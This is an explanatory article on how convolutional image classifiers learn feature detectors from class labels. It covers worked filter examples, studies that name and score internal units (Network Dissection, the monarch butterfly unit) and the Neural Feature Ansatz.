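# Why convolutional networks learn feature detectors without supervision, and what this means for trusting their decisions

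## What is a convolutional network, and in what sense are its features unsupervised?

A convolutional network is a neural network for data that lie on a grid, especially images. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image, measures how well the pixels at each position match each filter, and repeats the operation on the results through several layers. The last layer gives a score for every class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. The design goes back to Yann LeCun's work around 1990. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a version called LeNet-5 that was already reading millions of bank cheques a month. Most computer vision researchers paid little attention until 2012, when a much larger network won the ImageNet competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared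 with 26.1% for the runner-up (Zeiler and Fergus, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2014).

Earlier image classifiers had two parts: a hand-designed feature extractor that turned the image into a list of measurements, and a trainable classifier that sorted the lists. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical extractor, which cuts the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and records the edges in each square under nine directions, so a picture of 320 by 240 pixels becomes a list of 10,800 numbers. People had decided that edge directions matter and programmed the extractor to measure them. The designers of a convolutional network set the number and size of its filters, and training sets the numbers inside them. The trained network contains units that respond to edges, textures, wheels and dogs' faces, although nobody programmed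 it to detect these. A feature is a property of images that some internal state of the network responds to in this way. Features also matter for trust, because a network that recognizes cars by their wheels seems more dependable than one that recognizes them by the road.

### One filter, worked by hand

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose a filter has three rows of weights, each (−1, 0, 1), and lies over a patch of nine pixels that is dark except for a bright right-hand column, so that each row of the patch is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it and adding the products gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 for each row, and 3 for the whole patch. On a patch of uniform brightness, the −1 and the 1 cancel in every row, so the sum is 0. If the bright column is on the left instead, the sum is −3.

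The network then passes the sum through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. So −3 becomes 0, and an edge with its bright side on the left produces no response. To detect both kinds of edge, the network needs a second filter with the signs reversed.

| Patch | Rows | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
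| Vertical edge, bright on the right | (0, 0, 1) three times | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform | (1, 1, 1) three times | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | (1, 0, 0) three times | −3 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge, bright at the bottom | (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Fainter vertical edge, bright on the right | (0, 0, ⅔) three times | 2 | 2 |

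A diagonal edge at full contrast and a vertical edge at two-thirds contrast both give 2, so the number alone isn't enough to tell which one the patch contained. Each filter has a bias, a constant that the network adds before the activation function. With a bias of −2.5, the full-contrast vertical edge would still give 0.5, while the diagonal edge and the fainter vertical edge would both give zero. Buckner, in *Deep Learning*, an introduction for philosophers, notes that researchers sometimes call the ReLU step the "detector" stage, because a signal goes on to the next layer only where the filter has found its pattern. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined detecting for their students as giving a high output if the feature is present. That definition doesn't specify how low the output must be when the feature is absent, and people disagree about this for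 real units.

### From edges to class scores

Convolution means repeating the sum at every position. A 3 by 3 filter fits into a 7 by 7 image at 25 positions, and the 25 results form a 5 by 5 grid called the filter's activation map. A unit of a convolutional layer is one channel, which is the same filter applied at every position. In the fully connected layers near the end of a network, which have no positions, a unit is a single neuron.

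A colour image consists of three grids, for red, green and blue, so a 5 by 5 filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and a bias. Li and colleagues count 760 adjustable numbers in a layer of ten such filters, which turns a 32 by 32 image, with a border of zeros around it, into 10,240 outputs. If every output had its own weight for every input value, the same layer would need more than 31 million. Using the same weights across the whole image is justified by an assumption that LeCun and colleagues spelled out in 1998, that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful everywhere else in it. It also means that when an object moves across the image, the response in the activation map moves with it.

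Once the network has detected a feature, the feature's exact position no longer matters. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a network can recognise a seven from a roughly horizontal stroke that ends at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and a roughly vertical stroke that ends lower down. The precise positions vary with the handwriting and would only mislead the network. Pooling layers therefore shrink each activation map. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, so a map with the rows (1, 1, 2, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (3, 2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes one with the rows (6, 8) and (3, 4). If the strongest response shifts by a pixel within its block, the pooled map stays the same. Max pooling has no weights to learn.

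The next convolutional layer takes the shrunken maps as its input. Its filters usually have weights for every one of these maps, so a filter can detect a corner by adding the response to a horizontal edge to the response to a vertical edge just below the horizontal edge's right end. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the hierarchy that can result, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects.

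Each layer also draws on more of the image than the one before. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position. With filters of K by K pixels and no pooling, it is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide after L layers. With 3 by 3 filters, two layers cover 5 pixels, ten cover 21, and 112 are needed to cover an image 224 pixels wide. Pooling widens the receptive field much faster, because after each halving of the maps a later filter reaches twice as far across the original image. Moving a filter by two pixels at a time has the same effect. In the eight-layer network of Zeiler and Fergus, the grid shrinks from 224 positions across to 6, while the number of units in a layer grows from 96 in the first to 256 in the fifth.

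Those convolutional layers output 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers combine them, and the last layer, the readout, computes one weighted sum per class. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reported one network's scores as 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, 1.0 for Arctic fox and 0.4 for white wolf. Each score adds up contributions from thousands of units, so a high activation in one unit does not necessarily determine the class.

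### Training on class labels

Before training, the filters hold small starting values and the network's scores are useless. Training starts by running images of known class through the network and measuring the error with a loss function, usually cross-entropy. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) gives its standard form as L = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Only the correct class contributes to the sum, so the loss is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Backpropagation then works backwards from the readout to the first layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find, for each weight w, how fast the loss would change if w grew slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. Gradient descent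 moves every weight in every filter a small step against its gradient, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and the process repeats with the next batch of images. Zeiler and Fergus used batches of 128 and went through 1.3 million photographs 70 times, which took around 12 days on a single graphics card.

The loss has no term for edges or wheels. The label "car" affects a first-layer filter only through a long product of derivatives, and the same procedure would run unchanged if the labels were arbitrary. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied units that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They were struck that such units exist, since the network had "no explicit incentive" to form them. Training rewarded only the classification of whole images, so curve detectors presumably formed because they help to tell the classes apart.

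### Three senses of "without supervision"

Researchers call this kind of training supervised because, as Buckner explains, the error signal comes from a training set labeled with the correct answers. It can still be correct to say that such a network learns features "without supervision", but the phrase has three meanings.

Calling a network's features "unsupervised" can mean that labels exist for whole images but not for features. For example, a photograph may be labelled "car" without any indication of where the wheels are or that wheels are worth noticing. LeCun and colleagues had this in mind in 1998 when they described convolutional networks as "synthesizing their own feature extractor". This meaning excludes extractors designed by hand and wheel detectors trained on photographs with the wheels outlined.

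"Unsupervised" can also mean that features are learned without any labels. Around 2006, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recalled, researchers began to train networks layer by layer, so that each layer could reconstruct the activity of the one below it. They used labels only at the end, to fine-tune the whole network. Other methods, usually called self-supervised learning, take the training task from the images themselves. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* mentions restoring the colours of an image and predicting the order of video frames. The network still has a target and a loss, but no person has to label the data.

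Finally, the phrase can mean that there is no training. The filters keep their random starting values, so any selectivity in the units must come from chance and the architecture. Among patches of equal overall strength, any filter gives its largest sum for the one whose pixel values are proportional to its weights, so even an untrained unit responds most strongly to a particular pattern. The architecture is also in place before training. Buckner reports one interpretation on which it amounts to a set of strong built-in assumptions, for instance that complex features consist of simpler ones and that a feature may appear anywhere in the image.

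The main subject here is the features that networks learn from labels for whole images. Comparing these networks with untrained ones and ones trained without labels helps separate the effect of the class labels from the effects of the images and the architecture.

### What a wheel detector would show

According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Since then, transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch use information from every other, have replaced them in much of the field. Convolutional networks are still used where data or computing power is limited. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned convolutional networks still outperform compact transformers on small and medium-sized sets of medical images. *Towards Autonomous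 Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* cites medical benchmarks on which transformers do better, although they need more data and computing power. For phones and other small devices, *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) describes hybrids such as MobileViT, which combines convolution with a transformer.

In use, a network receives images that its makers did not choose. Distribution shift is a difference between these images and the ones in the training set. For example, Zeiler and Fergus found that features learned from ImageNet's pictures of single objects transferred less well to full street and room scenes. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with what the label stands for. Molnar gives the example of a network that would mistake a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background.

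Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, with weights that favour wheels in the lower part of its window and car windows in the upper part. Wheels seem a sensible cue for recognising a car, but finding a unit that detects them doesn't show that they led the network to answer "car". Zeiler and Fergus had earlier found a photograph, whose correct label was "car wheel", in which the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car. When they slid a grey square across the picture, the probability of the correct label fell most where the square covered the wheel. At least in that picture, the strongest activation was a poor guide to what the output depended on. Even if wheels did lead a network to answer "car", whether that is a reason to trust the answer is a separate question.

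## What do the internal units respond to, and do they deserve to be called detectors?

The weights of a first-layer filter apply directly to pixels, so researchers can print the filter as a small picture and see which edge or colour it matches. From the second layer on, the weights apply to activation maps, and printing them shows nothing recognisable. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced activations back to the image. They chose one strong activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse. They returned each pooled maximum to its original position, set negative values to zero, and used the same filters, flipped, to turn the maps of one layer into those of the layer below. The result is a rough picture of whatever in the photograph caused the activation.

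Zeiler and Fergus selected units at random, found each unit's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and reconstructed the image patterns that caused them. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and units in the third to textures such as mesh, or to text. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the part of an image that appeared in a reconstruction, the unit's activity dropped sharply. The reconstructions therefore show what drives a unit's strongest responses, but nine photographs out of 50,000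 can't show how often the unit also responds to something else.

### Naming units by their strongest images

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues counted how many units people could name in two networks with the architecture of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. One was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network is the more interesting case because its training labels did not indicate which photographs contained a bed or a lamp.

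They first identified the part of an image each unit responds to. In theory, a unit in the last convolutional layer, after pooling, has a receptive field 195 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. To find the region that matters in practice, they took the images that activated the unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in every copy with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. A large change in activation showed that the unit depended on the covered spot. They mapped these changes for each image, centred the maps on the position of the strongest response, and averaged them. The resulting region was about 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the object network. In the first layer, the measured width of 18 pixels was close to the theoretical 19.

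Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before submitting. A unit's precision is the share of images that fit its theme. A unit that workers labelled "legs" had a precision of 96%, a "lamps" unit 84%, a "pool table" unit 70% and a "shrubs" unit 54%. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues set.

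In both networks, more of the units in the early layers responded to simple elements and colours, and more of those in the later layers responded to objects and scenes. The scene network had more units for whole objects than the object network, and fewer for parts of objects. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, leaving 141 that did. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a particular type. Zhou and colleagues gave no such total for the object network, where 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs and several more to dogs' bodies or legs. The category "object" is broad here, since the list for the scene network includes grass, sky and floor.

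Precision is the share of a detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases to which it responds. The 60 images measure only precision, and only for the strongest responses. But Zhou and colleagues also tested the scene network on 8,220 photographs in which people had labelled all the objects, and reported average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The detectors differed widely in quality, with an average precision of 81% for beds, 47% for buildings, 36% for sofas and 13% for wardrobes.

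### Scoring units against labelled pixels

In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human naming with an automatic comparison. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to single pixels. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged its activation maps to the size of the images and kept the pixels above that level. Then they compared these active pixels with the pixels that carry a given label, using a ratio called intersection over union:

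IoU = (pixels that are active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept, computed over the whole collection, exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU.

The cut-off is low. If P is precision and R is recall, both measured in pixels, then IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1). A unit passes if both are 8%, or if one is 100% and the other is 5%. But the activation threshold makes high scores hard to reach. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel is correct. Two of the better units, both in the much deeper ResNet-152, scored 0.293 for trains and 0.216 for dogs. Bau and colleagues noted that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their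 counts are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers. ResNet-152 had the most detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes produced more detectors than training on objects.

They also checked the automatic labels against human descriptions for AlexNet trained on scenes. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), broke the results down by type of feature. In the table, a unit counts as describable if some raters wrote a description of it and others accepted the description. The last two columns show the raters' approval of the human and automatic labels for those units.

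| Layer | Units | Describable | Colour or texture | Object | Part, material or scene | Human labels approved | Automatic labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 6 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 30 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45 | 91% | 71% |

The fifth layer has 114 object units by this count and 141 by the 2015 count, for the same architecture and the same collection of scenes, so the number depends on the procedure, as do the names. Raters described one fourth-layer unit as responding to windows, while the automatic method matched it to a chequered texture. Another was labelled "horizontal lines" by the raters and "crosswalk" by the method. A GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.144 for airplanes also responded to white ellipsoids. A unit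 can't score well for a feature missing from the list of concepts, however reliably it responds to that feature.

### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that such methods make units look far more selective than they are. They ran ImageNet's photographs through an AlexNet trained on objects, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed over 5,000 units in the last three layers before the readout. Unit fc6.1199, in the first fully connected layer, seemed to be a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 were monarchs, a precision of 98%. But the data contained 1,241 monarchs, so about 95% of them activated the unit less strongly than those 60 images did, and 72 did not activate it at all.

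A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also more other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of the other images to which the unit does not respond. Informedness is 0 for a unit that responds at random and 1 for a perfect detector, and fc6.1199 reached 0.82. Even so, they reported that more than 99% of the images above the best threshold were not monarchs. They concluded that image classifiers of this kind "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

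The figure of 59 out of 1,241 doesn't show that the unit is a poor monarch detector. Only 60 images lie above that threshold, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of 4.8% there. The figure is a fair criticism of naming units by their top 60 images, because that method gives no information about recall.

The false alarms occur largely because monarchs are rare. Only about 1 in 580 images shows one, so a small error rate on the other 720,295 produces far more false alarms than there are monarchs. The figures in the table are for the most favourable case, in which a unit responds to all 1,241 monarchs.

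| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 72,000 | 1.7% |
| 1% | about 7,200 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 720 | 63% |
| 0.01% | about 72 | 95% |

An informedness of 0.82 requires a recall of at least 82% and a false-positive rate of at most 18%. If half of the images showed monarchs and the other half resembled the rest of ImageNet, at least 84% of the unit's responses at the same threshold would be to monarchs.

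The objection is still partly right, because no unit in the study separated any class completely from the rest. The best unit, in the second fully connected layer, responded more strongly to at least one image of something else than to 92% of the monarch butterflies. Complete separation is a strict test, though, since one odd photograph among 720,000 is enough for a unit to fail it.

Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Of the 100 images that most strongly activated one VGG-16 unit, 53 showed buses, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But none of the top 100 images showed a bus for the unit with the highest bus IoU in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The rarity of buses can't explain this, because there were enough to fill all 100 places. A unit can pass the overlap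 test for a concept and still respond most strongly to something else.

### Synthetic images

A unit may respond to a pattern that no photograph shows in isolation. Activation maximisation deals with this by constructing an image, with the aim of finding x* = argmax φ(x), the image x that gives the unit's highest activation φ(x). It starts from an initial image, uses backpropagation to find how the activation would change with each pixel, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, instead of the weights, to increase the activation.

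Adjusting pixels freely often gives noisy pictures that people can't interpret, so Gale and colleagues searched only among images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier pointed out that the method also needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about how much an image can vary before the unit stops responding.

Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units and asked five or six volunteers per unit whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer. These percentages are weaker evidence against object detectors than they appear, because only 59.3% of the output units met the same threshold. Each output unit stands for one ImageNet class, so nearly all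 of them should have met it. The instructions also told volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfect fur detector would have failed the test.

### A wrong name or a poor detector?

Gale and colleagues scored units against ImageNet's class names, whereas the workers in the 2015 study could write "legs" or "vertical lines". A unit that responds only to orange patches with black veins would detect that pattern very well but would be a mediocre detector of monarchs. Gale and colleagues accepted that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. Their results therefore count against calling it a monarch detector, but leave open whether it detects something else.

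*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how to choose between names for a unit. In its example, a unit responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The name "animal" gives perfect precision, because every response is to an animal, but the unit misses half of the animals. The name "dog" gives perfect recall, but one response in three is wrong. Only "pet", the right name, gives perfect precision and recall. It also has the highest IoU, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

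Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by checking whether the score falls when a concept becomes too narrow or too broad. Only five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. A measure based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly failed. They call it "recall" because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity. Network Dissection used a sound measure with a lenient cut-off, while the 75% rule of 2015 used a measure that can't tell a fitting name from one that is too broad.

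For simple features, experimenters can avoid the problem of names by varying the feature themselves. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair showed AlexNet 362 white shapes on a black background, which neuroscientists had designed to test neurons in V4, a visual area of the primate brain. They described each unit by the curvature it prefers and where on a shape's outline that curvature must lie. One second-layer unit preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and predictions based on this description had a correlation of 0.78 with its responses to all 362 shapes, weak as well as strong. Many other units fitted such descriptions about as well as good examples of V4 neurons do.

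Some units can't be described by a single name. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) observe in *DUNE* that units in modern networks often respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. They look at which units in the layer below contributed to each strong response, group responses with similar contributions, and replace the unit with one subunit per group. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the network's output stays the same. Such a unit has poor precision as a dog detector, even if one of its subunits detects dogs well.

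### Newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from AlexNet, and later networks classify images much more accurately. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a guessing game to compare nine models. People saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it strongly. Units in more capable models were not reliably easier to understand. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, people chose correctly 83% of the time.

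Some of that success came from elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the game but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what it detects. Guessing would have given 50%, but people still got 60% right for ResNet-50 because they could rule out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples. The strongly activating examples therefore added 23 percentage points to the original score of 83%, which was 33 points above chance. For a vision transformer, the two scores were 80% and 54%, so the strongly activating examples added 26 points, more than for ResNet-50.

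Automatic measures do not require experiments with human participants. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed a score that correlates well with human results and applied it to more than 70 million units, according to the project's page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

Better convolutional networks may have somewhat clearer units, but recent comparisons do not all agree. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used computed measures, such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and checked them against human judgments. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower, and so did transformers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested output units with people and also found a transformer harder to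 interpret, but found no significant difference between ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. The ranking of convolutional networks and transformers also changes with the test.

### What standard should a detector meet?

Gale and colleagues considered several standards for calling a unit a detector. The strictest is perfect precision and recall. A more moderate one is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most members of a class and its hits outnumber its false alarms. Even the moderate standard requires a false-positive rate below about 0.17% for a class as rare as monarchs in ImageNet. The same unit might pass easily in a collection made up mostly of butterflies, so the result depends on the collection as much as on the unit.

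A network can combine evidence from many units, so no single unit has to identify a class reliably. Suppose a unit responds to 90% of monarchs and 10% of other images. A response then multiplies the odds of a monarch by nine, from 1:580 to about 1:64, so anyone who concluded "monarch" from this unit would be wrong more than 98% of the time. But if three such units make their errors independently, and all three respond, the probability of a monarch is 56%. With four it is 92%. Real units often make the same errors, so a network would need more of them, but the next layer can draw on thousands. Gale and colleagues had kept only correctly classified images, so AlexNet must have recognised the 72 monarchs for which fc6.1199 had an activation of zero, even though that unit contributed nothing.

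Someone who looks at a single unit to learn what the network has found in an image has no other units to correct that unit's errors. For this purpose, calling the unit a "detector" is informative only if you also give the feature, the threshold, the precision and recall at that threshold, and how common the feature was in the test images. Judged by average precision on fully labelled scenes, the name fits the scene network's bed detector (81%) well and its wardrobe detector (13%) poorly.

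## Why does training on class labels alone produce feature detectors?

Training on labels such as "car" changes a network's filters until they respond to edges and wheels, even though the labels contain no information about either. The simplest example of how this happens is the first training step of a network whose filter weights all start at zero.

### One step from zero weights

Suppose a network has a single 3 by 3 filter, w, and must tell apart two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Its score for an image is f = Σⱼ φ(w · xⱼ). Here xⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, w · xⱼ is the usual sum of weights times pixels, and φ is an activation function. Let φ be the hyperbolic tangent, which is 0 at 0 and has a slope of 1 there. (The ReLU has a corner at 0 and so no definite slope.) If the loss is the squared error, L = (1/2n) Σ (y − f)² over n training images, the chain rule gives

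∂L/∂w = −(1/n) Σ (y − f) Σⱼ φ′(w · xⱼ) xⱼ

While w is zero, every score is 0 and every slope is 1. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore turns the filter into

w = (η/n) Σ y Σⱼ xⱼ

Training produces a label-weighted sum of patches by adding all the patches from one class and subtracting all the patches from the other. Anything equally common in both classes cancels, leaving the difference in the filter.

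For example, let each class have one image with two patches. The first image contains a vertical edge that is bright on the right, with rows (0, 0, 1), and a uniform patch, with rows (1, 1, 1). The second contains an edge that is bright on the left, with rows (1, 0, 0), and the same uniform patch. Each row of the filter becomes a multiple of

(0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (−1, 0, 1)

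which is the edge filter from the first worked example. Nobody labelled the edges. They were simply what differed between the classes.

If the network had many filters that all started at zero, the first step would make each one a multiple of this same pattern, so that step could produce only one feature. Real networks start from small random values and take many thousands of steps. The factor y − f equals the label at the first step and the remaining error after that. Images that already have the right score then contribute little, and the filters change towards whatever distinguishes the others.

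### Filters and the pixels that change the output

After many steps there is no such simple formula for the filters. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Convolutional Neural Feature Ansatz, a relation between two tables of numbers that should hold for trained networks. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution.

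A table called the filter covariance describes the filters of a layer. If the filters read 3 by 3 patches of a colour image, each has 27 weights, one for each number in the patch, and the table is 27 by 27. The entry in row i and column j is the product of a filter's ith and jth weights, summed over all filters. If each row of a matrix W holds the weights of one filter, the table is WᵀW.

The other table describes the network's output. For one patch of one image, backpropagation can find how fast the output f would change with each of the 27 numbers. These rates form the gradient ∇f. Multiplying every rate by every other gives a 27 by 27 table again, and its average over all patches and training images is the average gradient outer product. According to the ansatz, the two tables are proportional:

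WᵀW ∝ Σ (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

The filters give the most weight to the combinations of pixels whose changes affect the output most. In deeper layers, the same is true of combinations of the previous layer's activations.

Beaglehole and colleagues computed both tables for AlexNet and for all the VGG and ResNet networks that the software library PyTorch provides pretrained on ImageNet. The correlation between the tables averaged above 0.9 in most of these networks and was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13. The agreement is more impressive because training these networks involved many practical refinements that no simple theory covers.

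Some of the correlation comes from the architecture, however. A patch can affect the output only through the filters, so every gradient is a weighted sum of the filters. The second table therefore has the form WᵀKW, where K describes how the output depends on the filters' responses. If the later layers used all the responses equally and independently, K would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the ansatz would hold exactly, whatever the filters were. But the correlation was lower in untrained ResNets than in trained ones, so the architecture can't account for all of it.

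Beaglehole and colleagues proved the ansatz for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under conditions that hold for the hyperbolic tangent if the later layers start out constant. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the label-weighted sum, s, so WᵀW is a multiple of ssᵀ. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the filters, so it is also a multiple of s, and the second table is therefore a multiple of ssᵀ too. The proof does not cover later steps. The evidence for those is the measured correlations.

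Even where the ansatz holds, it doesn't determine what any single unit responds to. A pair of filters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same covariance as a pair with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The ansatz can therefore explain why a layer as a whole is sensitive to certain directions, but not why one unit responds to dogs.

### Edge detectors from a kernel machine

The ansatz is also circular as an explanation, because the filters match what the output depends on, but the output depends on the filters. To avoid this, Beaglehole and colleagues started with a kernel machine, which has no filters. It predicts an image's label from the image's similarity to each training image, using a similarity measure that normally stays fixed. They fitted the machine to labelled images, computed its average gradient outer product over patches, used the resulting table to reweight the pixels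 in every patch, and fitted the machine again, for up to five rounds.

They tried this on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table's leading eigenvectors, the directions it amplifies most, looked like edge detectors. When they applied the same table to ImageNet photographs, which are far larger and show quite different things, it picked out edges there too. One of their similarity measures derives from the mathematics of infinitely wide convolutional networks, so it is not wholly independent of such networks. But the Laplace kernel, a standard measure with no such origin, also led to edge detectors. Edge detectors can therefore form without backpropagation through layers of filters. They can also form without labels, since edge filters can be learned from the statistics of unlabelled images.

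To imitate a deep network, they repeated the procedure in layers. After each round of learning, they passed the images through random filters drawn to match the table, then ran the next round on the outputs. The results table below gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Its last column is for a small network with three convolutional layers.

| Images | Fixed kernel | Features learned in one layer | Features learned in several layers | Small convolutional network |
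|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |

Learning features in more than one layer helped on house numbers and characters but made no difference on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network trained by the same researchers reached 95.1%. The procedure reproduces the first layer of a convolutional network well, but not most of the benefit of deeper layers. The ansatz takes the input to each layer as given, so it doesn't explain why one layer's features should be useful input for the next.

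### Exceptions to the ansatz

Work from 2025 has shown that the ansatz generally holds but has exceptions. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a more general version, in which the filter covariance is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product. They proved that the power is 1/L for networks of L layers with no activation functions, given suitable starting weights or weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step.

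With activation functions, the ansatz can fail even in a network that fits its task perfectly. The paper's example adds the positive parts of two inputs, [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊. The filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the filter covariance has zeros off the diagonal. But the output depends on both inputs when both are positive, so the average gradient outer product has nonzero entries there. Its rows are (½, ¼) and (¼, ½), and no power of this matrix is proportional to the filter covariance. Adding a third filter, (1, 1), makes the ansatz hold exactly, even though that filter's response has no effect on the output.

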